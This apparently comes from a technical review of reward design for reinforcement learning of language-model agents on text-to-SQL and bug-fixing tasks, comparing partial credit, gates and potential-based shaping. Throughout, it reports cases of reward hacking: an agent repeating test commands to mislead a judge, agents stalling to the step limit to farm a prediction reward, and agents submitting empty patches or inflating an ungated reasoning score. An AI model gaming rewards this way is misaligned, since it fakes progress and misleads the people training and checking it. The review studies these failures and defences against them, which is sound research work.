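In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) saw similar reward farming in a 9-billion-parameter language model they trained to fix bugs in real software. The agent first writes a plan, and a labelling system divides its later steps into the plan's stages. Steps in a stage get a bonus if the stage met its goal and a penalty if it did not. Programs check some goals, and a language model judges the rest. If a goal calls for repeated attempts at a fix, the agent can mislead the judge by running the same test command several times.

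In a failed attempt, a step scores −0.8 if its stage met the goal and −1.2 if it did not. Any step in a successful attempt scores at least 0.5, so stage credit alone can't lift a failure above a success. But when every attempt in a group fails, the only differences in score are between −0.8 and −1.2. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this small gap into full-sized advantages, as it did for the useless queries in the previous section.

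To discourage farming, Wang and colleagues added a check for repeated commands, commands that do nothing and similar patterns. A step that matches one of these patterns scores −1 or lower. The check never gives a bonus, so it doesn't add a new reward that agents could farm.

The untrained model scored 44.0% on SWE-bench Verified. In a short training run with this penalty, the agent's score reached 56.0% and repeated commands almost disappeared. Without the penalty, its score reached 49.4% and repeated commands became 66.8% more common than before training. The agent still improved while farming reward, but by less than half as much.

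An agent trained only on final results improved for about 15 updates but fell back to near its starting score by the 20th, while the agent with guarded step rewards improved throughout the 30 updates. This is encouraging for step rewards, though the researchers do not appear to have repeated either run.

### Credit for exploring a database

*TRUST-SQL* comes closer to isolating the effect of step credit, because it varies when the agent earns the credit, how much the credit is worth and which tokens receive it. The agent gets a question but no schema. It must explore the database, propose the tables and columns it needs, generate and test a query, and confirm the final answer. A correct result earns 1, a query that runs but returns the wrong result earns 0.2, and following the required procedure earns another 0.1.

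In its basic form, the schema credit is 1 if the proposed tables and columns exactly match those in the reference query, and 0 otherwise. Only the last proposal counts, so the agent can't earn the credit twice. The researchers compute a separate advantage for this credit and apply it only to tokens up to the last proposal, while the execution and procedure rewards apply to the whole attempt. This keeps the credit for a good proposal from reinforcing the SQL that came after it. A weight, λ, sets how much the schema advantage counts in the update.

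The table gives execution accuracy on BIRD. "Gated" means that the agent receives schema credit only if its final query is also correct.

| Schema credit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, execution and procedure rewards only | 60.9 |
| Added to the final reward, one shared advantage | 58.7 |
| Separate advantage, not gated | 52.7 |
| Separate advantage, gated, λ = 0.125 | 64.0 |
| Separate advantage, gated, λ = 0.25 | 64.5 |
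| Separate advantage, gated, λ = 0.375 | 54.2 |
| Separate advantage, gated, partial credit for extra columns | 64.0 |

The agent rewarded for a correct schema regardless of the result did 8.2 points worse than the one given no schema reward. It also took the most turns, averaging 6.71 compared with 5.64 for the gated version. The schema reward was given only once, so the agent could not collect it repeatedly, as in the boat race. More likely, the agent learned to keep exploring because that improved its chance of an exact match, at the expense of writing the query.

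With the gate, the agent earns no schema credit when its query is wrong, so the credit doesn't help with groups in which every attempt fails. It does distinguish between correct attempts, favouring those whose proposals contained only what the reference query used, and this beat execution alone by 3.6 points. *OpenReward* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a model that judges long answers by looking up evidence. The model searched too much when its tool-use reward had no gate, and too little when only its final judgement was rewarded.

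Adding the schema credit to the final reward at a weight of 0.25 lowered accuracy by 2.2 points compared with omitting it. Every token in an attempt received the same advantage under this combined reward, so exploration and query-writing were each credited for the other's results as well as their own. *TRUST-SQL* reports a 9.9% relative improvement over standard GRPO, using the combined-reward version as the baseline. The improvement over training with the execution reward alone is 5.9%.

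The drop at λ = 0.375 is harder to explain. Accuracy fell by more than ten points and the agent took many more turns, although the schema credit was apparently still gated. The size of a step reward therefore still matters when the reward is gated. The gaps of eight and ten points are too large to come from the choice of test questions, but the researchers do not report repeat training runs, so some of them could reflect unstable training. The half-point difference between 64.0 and 64.5 is about eight questions, which is weak evidence of a real difference.

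They also trained an agent without the supervised warm-up, in which the model first imitates good examples of the whole procedure. This agent learned to query every table and column in its first turn and to finish in about four actions. Four is the fewest that can earn the procedure reward, which requires each kind of action at least once. Accuracy was 59.9%, compared with 64.9% for a 4-billion-parameter model with both stages of training and 46.2% with the warm-up alone.

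Whether this was gaming depends on what the designer wanted. The agent still answered most questions correctly, but it had turned the task back into the ordinary one, in which it sees the whole schema. That works on BIRD but would fail on a database too large to read at once. Training with a limit of 12 turns instead of 10 sharply increased the number of turns the agent took and lowered its accuracy.

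### Paying for progress instead of steps

A more general remedy is to pay the agent when it reaches a better state and charge it when it leaves. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out exactly when such a reward is safe. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives every state a number. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

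γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that sets how much a reward is worth if it arrives one step later. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.99 if it comes a step later and about 0.98 if it comes two steps later. The theorem is that any policy that was optimal without the extra reward is still optimal with it, and the other way round.

The proof is short. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

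[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the first and last remain. If the potential of the final state is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which doesn't depend on what the agent did. Every policy's expected reward from a given starting state shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

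A loop of two states shows the difference from a plain bonus. Suppose a code-repair agent starts with a correct but untested program. Running the tests changes the program's state to tested, and a harmless edit changes it back to untested. The agent can end the episode at any time for a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

A plain bonus gives 0.1 for each test run after an edit. The potential-based version sets Φ to 0.1 in the tested state and 0 in the untested and final states. With a discount factor of 0.99, testing then earns 0.99 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.099, and editing earns 0.99 × 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. Since the edit comes one step later, its discounted value is −0.099, so the total reward for testing and then editing is zero.

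| What the agent does | No step reward | Plain bonus | Potential difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends at once | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tests, then ends | 0.99 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| Tests, edits, tests again, then ends | 0.97 | 1.17 | 0.97 |
| Tests and edits forever | 0.00 | 5.03 | 0.00 |

The plain bonus makes never finishing the best policy, whereas the potential difference leaves every total the same as with no step reward. The cyclist's reward had the same fault as the plain bonus, because it rewarded progress without penalizing movement back. A potential of −0.05 for each failing test would also close the gap in the Stanford table, because the penalty for breaking a test would then equal the reward for fixing one.

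Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an added reward that is not a potential difference can make the agent prefer a worse policy in some environment, unless the designer knows more about how the environment behaves. Such rewards don't always fail, since the gated schema credit is not a potential difference and it improved accuracy.

A potential can also speed up learning. Klassen explains that the ideal Φ is the reward an optimal agent could still expect from each state, because the agent would then learn immediately whether a step had improved its prospects. Nobody has that function for a real coding task, but an estimate based on the number of completed subgoals may be a usable substitute.

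### Where the theorem needs care

The theorem requires Φ to depend only on the state, and what counts as a state is less obvious for a language model than for a cyclist. Clay and colleagues follow the common convention that the state is all the text so far. That text only grows, so the agent never returns to an earlier state, and a designer could define Φ as the total of all bonuses earned up to that point. With γ = 1, every plain bonus would then be a potential difference. If Φ didn't have to be zero at the end, the agent would receive the same rewards as under the original bonus scheme. Requiring Φ to be zero prevents this because the last step then subtracts all the bonuses the agent has earned.

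The final potential also matters when an episode stops at a turn limit. If the Stanford controller ran out of steps in a high-potential state and kept that potential as reward, it would still gain by ending there. In *PhysEDA* (2026), which applies this kind of reward to chip design, the extra reward depends only on the final layout. It can be useful guidance, but it is partial credit for the result, and its safety depends on what Φ measures.

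Another difficulty is that standard GRPO can cancel the shaping rewards. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the method on the assumption that all reward arrives at the end. Suppose a program adds up each attempt's rewards, with γ = 1 and a final potential of zero. All the attempts in a group start from the same prompt, so the potential terms add the same constant to each total, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. A group of eight failures still produces no update. The shaping can't be gamed in this setup, but it helps only if the training algorithm assigns credit step by step.

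The theorem also doesn't cover what an agent learns before it reaches an optimal policy. When γ is 1 and steps carry no penalty, going round a loop before finishing earns the same total reward as finishing straight away. The SQL-ASTRA agent from the previous section fell into repetitive loops under this kind of reward, which penalized worse queries at the same rate as it rewarded better ones.

Finally, Φ has to stay fixed during training, as *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026) notes. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of a potential that changes. Agents carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation and, at each step, predicted features of what they would observe next. The potential was the accuracy of the latest prediction, and each step earned 0.1 times the change in accuracy. Because this potential scores the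 policy's own predictions, its value for a given situation changes as the policy does, even though the reward has the form of a potential difference. An agent can also raise the potential by staying where nothing surprising happens.

The agents learned to do this. At 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, prediction accuracy rose to 100%, episodes ran to the 50-step limit, and success fell to zero or nearly zero. Without the prediction reward, the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 43% of tasks with the same random seed. Making the prediction reward ten times smaller changed nothing, because the software treated each step as a separate sample and divided its reward by the standard deviation within the group. When every attempt had failed, this division cancelled the prediction reward's coefficient. The total over an episode was small, as the algebra implies, but the update did not use that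 total.

Wang could prevent the collapse but not reverse it. Discarding groups in which every attempt failed kept success at 41%. Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation gave 53%. The same method with no prediction reward reached 58%, a difference within the margin of error, so in this case the step reward had no measurable benefit once the change had made it safe. Wang trained most of these variants only once and used one family of models for all the main experiments.

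## Combining partial credit with the final result

Partial credit can help or hurt depending on how the designer combines it with the reward for a correct result. In *TRUST-SQL*, for example, schema credit lowered accuracy when the agent could earn it with a wrong query, but raised accuracy when only a correct query could earn it. A designer can adjust the weights of the reward terms, give partial credit only when a condition is met, or change the weights or the condition during training.

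### Weights and the ranking condition

The simplest way to combine partial credit with the final result is a weighted sum. At a minimum, the weights should guarantee that every correct attempt earns a higher reward than any wrong one. If this holds only for typical attempts, training will reinforce the wrong attempts that earn more than correct ones.

Pourreza and colleagues chose their weights for *Reasoning-SQL* to meet this condition. According to the pseudo-code in the paper's appendix, a correct query automatically gets the full judge score as well as the execution reward. It also gets the syntax point, because a query has to run to return the right result. Without these extra points, the execution weight of 3 could be too small, since a wrong query can earn up to 6 points from the other five terms.

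| Term | Correct query, right format | Wrong query |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | 3 | 0 |
| Judge | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Schema | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Word sequences | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Format | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Total | 7 to 9 | 0 to 6 |

The condition therefore holds by one point. A correct query in the wrong format could at worst tie with the highest-scoring incorrect query. In the Oslo example, even a correct query that resembled the reference much less than the subquery version does, with a schema similarity of 0.7 and a bigram similarity of 0.1, would earn 7.8. The near copy without DISTINCT earns at most 5.85.

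Small differences in the code could erase this margin. If a program gave correct queries no judge credit, that last query would earn 5.8, just below the near copy. Confusion over the judge's scale could also erase the margin. The judge's prompt specifies a score from 0 to 2, while the pseudo-code takes a score from 0 to 1 and doubles it. If a program doubled the raw score, the near copy could earn up to 7.85, just above the last query's 7.8.

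### Why ranking is not enough

The ranking condition compares correct attempts with wrong ones, so it has no effect on a group in which every attempt is wrong. Suppose a correct attempt would earn 1, but all eight attempts are wrong. Seven earn 0.1 in partial credit and one earns 0.2. The mean is 0.1125 and the standard deviation is about 0.033. The best attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.0875 / 0.033, or about 2.65, and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.38.

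| Group of eight | Advantages with division by the standard deviation | Advantages without it |
|---|---|---|
| One earns 1, seven earn 0 | 2.65 and −0.38 | 0.875 and −0.125 |
| One earns 0.2, seven earn 0.1 | 2.65 and −0.38 | 0.0875 and −0.0125 |

Even if the designer kept the partial credit small on purpose, GRPO with its standard formula reinforces the best wrong attempt as strongly as it would reinforce a lone correct answer.

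Without the division, the advantage in the all-wrong group is a tenth of the advantage of a lone correct answer, but these small advantages can add up. Suppose 19 groups in 20 are all wrong in this way and the other contains one success. The positive advantages for partial credit then total 19 × 0.0875, or 1.66, against 0.875 for the correct answer. That ratio is about 2 to 1, whereas with the division it would be 19 to 1. The optimizer can also undo some of the benefit of omitting the division. AdamW, a common choice, scales its steps by the size of recent gradients, so a long run of batches with no successes can still produce steps of ordinary size.

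Dropping the division can also stop the policy from learning a small reward that the designer wants it to learn. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a reward of −3 to 3 for correctness and 0 or 1 for format. Over five runs, the model trained with standard GRPO averaged 30.2% accuracy and put 76.3% of its answers in the right format. Without the division, it averaged 29.3% accuracy and put none of its answers in the right format. Liu and colleagues describe this as unstable training. A simpler explanation is that the format reward was too small relative to the correctness reward to have much effect.

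Their own method computes a separate advantage for each reward, takes the weighted sum of the advantages, and rescales the sums over the whole training batch. *CorrGRPO* (2026) addresses a related problem. Adding the rewards first lets the one with the largest scale dominate the standard deviation that divides them all.

The order of weighting and division matters. In *Socratic-SWE*, where the division cancels the weights, an empty patch could get an advantage of +0.98. Applying the same weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after the division would almost remove the incentive to submit one, because its advantage would be 0.5 × (−0.38) + 0.3 × (−0.38) + 0.2 × 1.73, or about +0.04, before any rescaling over the batch.

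Even weights that the division preserves may not set the priorities the designer intended, because a policy can learn to earn an easy reward long before a hard one. Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness reward fell. With a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how often answers ran over the limit, but cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

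### Gates

A gate gives a partial reward only if the final outcome is correct. When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers, the early drop in correctness mostly disappeared. With their method, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%. With standard GRPO it rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but accuracy fell by about a point on three of the other four benchmarks. More answers also exceeded the length limit, as expected, since wrong answers were no longer rewarded for being short.

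A length limit is a separate goal, not a sign of progress, so this experiment provides little evidence about partial credit for reasoning or intermediate steps. Learned scorers for such steps are riskier. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that rewarding outcomes can work better than scoring each step during reinforcement learning, because step scores are noisier and can lead to severe reward hacking.

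Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, which first circulated as *Posterior-GRPO*, used a gate to make such a scorer safer. Their policy writes out its reasoning and then a program. A separate reward model scores the reasoning from 0 to 1. To train it, a larger language model wrote reasoning for coding problems, then produced improved versions and versions with deliberate flaws, such as a factual error or a missing step. The reward model learned to prefer the better version in each pair. The full reward is

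format + outcome + (reasoning score if the program passes every test, otherwise 0)

where format and outcome are each 0 or 1. A correctly formatted answer therefore earns 1 if the program is wrong and between 2 and 3 if it is right.

Fan and colleagues compared this gate with adding the reasoning score whether or not the program worked. Without the gate, the average reasoning score was close to 1 within 50 steps, while performance on LiveCodeBench stagnated. With the gate, the score rose slowly and stayed moderate as performance improved. The policy learned to inflate the ungated score even though that version met the ranking condition apart from a possible tie, since a correctly formatted wrong answer could earn at most 2 and a correct one at least 2.

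Fan and colleagues also tried a soft gate, which multiplies the reasoning score by the share of tests passed. It did better than simple addition but worse than the hard gate. With the soft gate, a program that returns a constant and passes 80% of a lopsided test suite would still keep 80% of its reasoning score. These comparisons cover only the first 500 training steps on one benchmark, and they are shown as curves without reported repeat runs.

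The main results come from training a 7-billion-parameter model for 1,600 steps. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The average covers nine sets of problems, including the three from LiveCodeBench.

| Training | Average | LiveCodeBench, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 56.1 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| Format and outcome | 54.9 | 58.5 | 15.1 | 9.7 |
| With gated reasoning score | 58.5 | 68.3 | 20.8 | 9.7 |

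The gated score added 3.6 points to the average. This is a good result for a scorer that picked the better reasoning in only 62.6% of 219 hand-checked pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Part of the benefit may come from groups in which every program is correct, because the reasoning score still distinguishes between attempts. Some of those distinctions will be noise, but the damage is limited because every attempt the score could reinforce passes the tests.

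A gate gives no signal when every attempt fails. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on this kind of training, concludes that a hard gate should be used only once the model sometimes succeeds. The results for hard problems fit this. The percentages correspond to 7 of 72 hard problems solved both with and without the reasoning score, compared with a gain of 7 out of 94 on easy and medium problems. But in a shorter run, a 4-billion-parameter model solved one more hard problem with the gated score, so the evidence is thin.

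One way to address this is to keep a small ungated reward alongside the gated one. Fan and colleagues tried a scale that gives 1 to a program that passes every test, −0.3 to one that fails a test, −0.6 to one that crashes and −1 to one that doesn't compile. It distinguishes between kinds of failure and meets the ranking condition. After 400 steps, a model trained on the scale alone solved 40 of the 166 LiveCodeBench problems (24.1%), one trained on the gated reward alone solved 42 (25.3%), and one trained on both solved 45 (27.1%). These differences are small enough that the order could easily change in another run. The combination also solved fewer hard problems than either reward alone, although it should have helped most on those.

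Another option is to open the gate at an earlier milestone. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to repair software. It got 10 for a working patch, 0 for one that failed the tests, −1 for an empty patch and −2 for never submitting. It also earned 0.1 for each correctly formatted action, plus a reward for tool calls. When these step rewards were simply added to the final reward, 20 well-formed actions were enough to cancel the penalty for never submitting. The share of tasks on which the agent submitted anything fell from 47.6% to 1.4% over 100 training steps.

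In the gated version, the agent earned step rewards only if it submitted a patch that wasn't empty. The share of tasks with a submission rose to 93.8% after 75 training steps, then fell to 80.6% after 100. These figures are averages over three random seeds, so the gate prevented the collapse. But the agent repaired only 0.2% of the bugs, the same as before training. After 75 training steps it had changed the code in just 22.4% of tasks, so most of its submissions were empty. An empty patch earned no step rewards, but its outcome reward of −1 was still better than the −2 for submitting nothing. The agent therefore learned to pass the lowest milestone in the outcome reward, which the gate didn't affect.

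### Rewarding improvement between attempts

If an agent can revise its answer, the designer can also reward the change from one attempt to the next. *Progress-SQL* lets the policy write up to four queries for each question during training. After each wrong query, a program compares it with the reference query and reports to the policy which clauses differ. The similarity score averages bigram overlap and a clause-by-clause comparison of structure.

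| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct result on query 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 2, 1, 0.5 or 0.25 |
| Similarity rises by Δ from the first query to the last | Δ |
| Similarity does not rise | −0.25 |
| First and last queries both run | 0.5 |
| First query fails to run, last one runs | 0.25 |
| First query runs, last one fails to run | −0.25 |
| Required format | 0.5 |

Submitting the same query again earns no improvement reward, and intermediate queries don't count towards Δ, so the agent can't collect reward by repeatedly spoiling and repairing a query. The improvement reward has no gate, so the policy also gets a signal when all its queries are wrong.

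Because the reward has no gate, the weights fail the ranking condition. Suppose an agent starts with a poor query that runs and ends with a wrong one whose similarity to the reference is 0.7 higher. It earns 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.5, or 1.7. Another agent finds a correct answer on its third query, but that query is written unusually and is no more similar to the reference than its first. It earns 0.5 − 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5, or 1.25. The paper checks a different condition, that the highest possible reward tends to fall as the correct query comes later.

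Rewarding improvement can also favor an agent that starts with a poor query. Under the published formula, an agent whose first query is correct earns 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25, or 2.75, because its similarity can't rise. An agent whose first query runs but is poor, and whose second is correct, earns 2 + Δ, which is more than 2.75 if Δ is above 0.75. This follows from the formula, and the paper doesn't report that the model behaved this way under the standard settings.

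A related failure did occur when the researchers removed the discount for late answers, so that a correct result earned 2 on any query. A poor start followed by a correct answer could then earn 3 + Δ, which is always more than 2.75. During training, the total reward kept rising, while the average number of queries fell and then climbed back to a high level. Accuracy on BIRD was 47.5%, compared with 64.3% for the full method and 52.3% for the untrained model. Part of this drop comes from the test, which allowed only one query and no hints. According to the paper, the policy had come to rely on the hints to repair its queries and no longer had much reason to get the first one right.

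With the discount, the full method scored 3.1 points higher than ordinary single-query training, which lacks the hints and extra queries as well as the improvement reward. Removing either half of the similarity score lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 2.7 points, so similarity seems to help. But the researchers didn't try rewarding the final query's similarity directly, so it is unclear whether rewarding the change in similarity is any better.

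### Fading credit out or phasing it in

Partial credit is most useful before the policy can solve a task, which is a reason to reduce its weight as training goes on. Under standard GRPO, gradually reducing the weight lowers the influence of partial credit in groups that contain a correct attempt, but generally not in groups where every attempt is wrong. In the all-wrong group above, cutting the credits from 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.001 and 0.002 leaves the advantages at about 2.65 and −0.38. They change only when the weight reaches zero, or becomes so small that the constant some programs add to the standard deviation starts to matter.

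A weight applied after the division doesn't have this problem. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses such a weight to train a model that answers questions about images. It computes a separate advantage for each reward and raises the weight on the secondary one during training, so that reward is phased in rather than out. The designer can also switch a reward on or off completely. Ouyang and colleagues did this when they introduced their code rewards in stages, which avoided most of the damage from using them all at once.

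It is less clear which reward should come first. Fading out partial credit means using it first, but Sijwali and Saha's small model benefited from partial credit only after training on a pass-or-fail reward. If the policy has settled on useless attempts by the time the credit fades, removing the credit won't correct this, because every attempt will then score zero and the policy won't be updated.

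A designer could instead gate partial credit in groups where at least one attempt is correct and leave it ungated in groups where none is. This would limit ungated credit to the tasks that need it, and it would disappear from each task as the policy learned to solve it. But a policy could still game the credit on the tasks it can't solve.

| Method | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
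| Weights that meet the ranking condition | A wrong attempt outscoring a correct one | Gaming when every attempt in a group is wrong |
| No division by the standard deviation | Small credits having a full-sized effect | Small pushes adding up; useful small rewards having too little effect |
| Separate advantages, weighted after the division | The division cancelling the weights | An easy reward crowding out a hard one |
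| Gate on a correct result | Earning partial credit with a wrong result | No signal when every attempt fails |
| Gate on an earlier milestone | Collecting step rewards without reaching the milestone | Reaching the milestone without solving the task |
| Reward for improvement | Earning credit by repeating an attempt | Poor first attempts; wrong attempts outscoring correct ones |
| Fading or stages | Partial credit steering training after it has done its job | Bad habits from the early stages |

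## Paying only for a verified result

Many developers avoid most of these design problems by rewarding only a correct result. A program runs the finished attempt, checks the outcome and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. This leaves an agent little to exploit except the check itself, but it makes the reward sparse. Developers who use it put much of their effort into making sure the agent succeeds often enough to learn.

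### How a program computes the reward

In text-to-SQL, the program runs the attempt and the reference query on the same database and compares the results. If f(Q, D) is the table that query Q returns from database D, the reward is

1 if f(attempt, D) = f(reference, D), otherwise 0

The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) defines execution accuracy as the average of this quantity over all questions, so the training reward and the benchmark measure the same thing. The designer still has to decide when two tables count as equal. *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing programs differ in how they handle row order, sets of columns and empty results. For example, a program that ignores row order gives full marks to a query that lists the right customers in the wrong order, which is a mistake only if the question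 asked for a ranking.

For code, the program runs tests and gives a reward of 1 only if all of them pass. The tests should be hidden, or the agent could write code that handles only those cases. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, the software copies the tests into the agent's sandbox (an isolated computing environment) only after the agent has finished. *Maco-RL* (2026), which trains one agent on several kinds of task, gives 1 for a change to an existing project only if all tests of the new and old behaviour pass.

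Suppose three Oslo customers ordered in 2025 and one of them ordered twice. The reference query and the subquery version both return 3, while the near copy without DISTINCT returns 4. In a group with three copies of the reference, three subqueries and two near copies, each of the six correct attempts has an advantage of +0.58 and each near copy has −1.73. Training therefore reinforces both correct forms equally, whereas most of the similarity scores ranked the near copy above the subquery.

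Zero is also the lowest possible reward, so an attempt that fails the check can never score above its group's average. Training therefore never directly reinforces a failed attempt, whatever its other merits. The program that always returns −1 gets no reward for passing eight tests out of ten, and an empty patch gets none for leaving the old tests intact. The drawback is that the near-solution to the repeated-item task, which lacks only its last line, also gets no reward.

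### Arctic-Text2SQL-R1

Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, made the case for a simple reward in text-to-SQL. They trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters for the data company Snowflake with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per question and this reward:

- 1 if the query returns the same result as the reference
- 0.1 if it runs but returns a different result
- 0 otherwise

Snowflake contrasted this execution-based reward with teaching a model to imitate what SQL should look like. Yao and colleagues describe the reward as based solely on execution correctness, but the 0.1 for a wrong query that runs is partial credit. This partial credit makes no difference in a group where every query runs, because all the wrong ones get 0.1 and the standard GRPO formula gives the same advantages as for rewards of 0 and 1. When some queries crash and none is correct, the partial credit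 reinforces any query that runs, including a useless one.

The researchers also removed training questions whose reference query took more than five seconds to run, and those whose reference query returned an empty result, since any wrong query that found nothing would match it. This eliminated about 1,400 of BIRD's 9,428 training questions and 1,700 of Spider's. Adding synthetic questions didn't help at first. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 64.9% on BIRD's development set when trained on BIRD and Spider alone, and 64.6% when the unfiltered synthetic questions were added. Keeping only the synthetic questions that their best model at the time could answer at least once in ten attempts raised the score to 66.5%.

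The starting model mattered even more. The table shows development-set results for 32-billion-parameter models at different stages of the project. In online training, the model keeps generating new attempts as it learns.

| Starting model and training | BIRD accuracy |
|---|---|
| QwQ, built for mathematics and general reasoning | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, built for programming | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, online training | 66.6 |
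| OmniSQL, already fine-tuned on SQL, online training | 67.9 |
| OmniSQL, online training, improved prompt | 70.5 |

None of these changes involved the reward. QwQ started more than ten points behind Qwen2.5-Coder, and reinforcement learning did not close the gap. OmniSQL scored 64.5% before this training, so the final recipe added 6.0 points. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions gained 5.0 and 5.9 points, respectively.

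When Snowflake released the 32-billion-parameter model in May 2025, it scored 71.83% on BIRD's test set, the highest score at the time for a single model giving a single answer. This is good evidence that a nearly binary reward is enough to train a strong text-to-SQL model from a good starting point, but it doesn't show that more partial credit would have made the model worse.

Yao and colleagues do say that they tried other reward designs. None improved results significantly, and finer-grained rewards led to "lazy" behaviours, in which models earned easy short-term reward instead of producing correct queries. However, they mention this only once, without specifying which rewards they tried or giving any accuracy figures or examples of lazy queries. When they warn elsewhere that complex rewards invite hacking, they cite the theoretical paper by Skalse and colleagues.

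The closest thing Yao and colleagues have to a controlled comparison is with *Reasoning-SQL*. They retrained a 14-billion-parameter model on BIRD alone for three passes, and it scored 66.49% on the development set, compared with the 64.21% Pourreza and colleagues had reported. On Spider it scored 87.20%, compared with 81.43%. But the two projects filtered their training data differently, and Yao and colleagues were unsure whether the older figures involved trimming the schema first. Their filtering of the synthetic questions had changed accuracy by 1.9 points, almost as much as the 2.3-point gap on BIRD. The paper's text and table also name different starting models for this run, and those models' scores differed by 4.8 points before training.

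Comparisons with SQL-R1 and Think2SQL have similar problems, because those systems used different training data and procedures. Papicchio and colleagues changed only the reward in their test on a 4-billion-parameter model, and the Arctic reward led to lower accuracy than their own dense reward.

### Where BIRD results stand

Other developers have since passed 71.83%. According to Dave and colleagues, Databricks reached 73.56% with a single 32-billion-parameter model, and 75.68% when the model generated several queries and chose the most common result. Databricks also checked correctness directly, without a learned reward model. Google's Gemini-SQL2 raised the figure to 80.04%. In the same comparison, The Decoder gives scores of about 73% for the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 and 71% for Claude Opus 4.6, also a general-purpose model.

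Systems that combine several models and steps have done slightly better. Agentar-Scale-SQL, which Dave and colleagues list as the best published result at 81.67%, generates many candidate queries, repairs them and runs a tournament to choose one. One of its two query generators was trained with the same rewards of 1 and 0.1 as Arctic-Text2SQL-R1. In August 2026, Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL* reported a top leaderboard score of 82%, 11 points below the human score.

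The same post introduces ReViSQL-K2.6, which scored 91.37% with one answer per question and 92.97% when it voted among 16 answers. These scores aren't comparable with the leaderboard because they come from a smaller set of BIRD questions whose errors experts had corrected. The model's reward depends almost entirely on the outcome. It earns the main reward if its query returns a matching result, and it receives small penalties of 0.1 or 0.2 if it skips a required analysis of the background information or if a separate program finds that the query isn't equivalent to the reference.

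### What other developers reward

The Chinese company DeepSeek preferred rule-based checks before text-to-SQL researchers studied the question. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes running programs against test cases and calls such rules "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used the same kind of check to train a reasoning model, with equally weighted rewards for correctness and for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. The model's accuracy on AIME competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

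The DeepSeek researchers chose not to use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies hack them during large-scale training and because retraining them is expensive. These are reasons to avoid a learned scorer, and they don't settle whether a program that passes half its tests should earn partial credit. In describing the reward, the researchers say only that programs are run against predefined tests. They did use learned models to score helpfulness and safety in ordinary conversation, but they introduced preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer use could lead to hacking.

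Agentica and Together AI gave no credit for passing only some tests when they trained DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter model for competition programming released in April 2025. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, a program had to pass every sampled test within a time limit. This was meant to stop the model from printing memorised answers to public tests or handling only the simple cases. The Decoder adds that for problems with many tests, the developers used the 15 hardest. This suits an all-or-nothing reward because a program that passes the hardest tests will usually pass the rest. DeepCoder solved 60.6% of the LiveCodeBench problems, up from 53.0% for the model it started from.

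Recent reports on coding agents differ on whether failed attempts earn any reward. *Rufus-Air* gives no reward for an attempt at a terminal or software task if the attempt fails any test. *Maco-RL* does the same for software tasks but not for office work involving email, calendars and documents. Office attempts are scored from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.70 earns a reward of 1, and any lower score is used as the reward. Attempts that score below 0.70 can therefore earn different rewards, but the agent gains nothing by improving an attempt from 0.70 to a perfect score.

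Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, chose partial credit deliberately. They work at the data company Surge AI and trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks that experts had written. For the 1,000 tasks that involve changing an existing project, the reward is

(share of requested checks passed) × (1 if all existing behaviour still works, otherwise 0)

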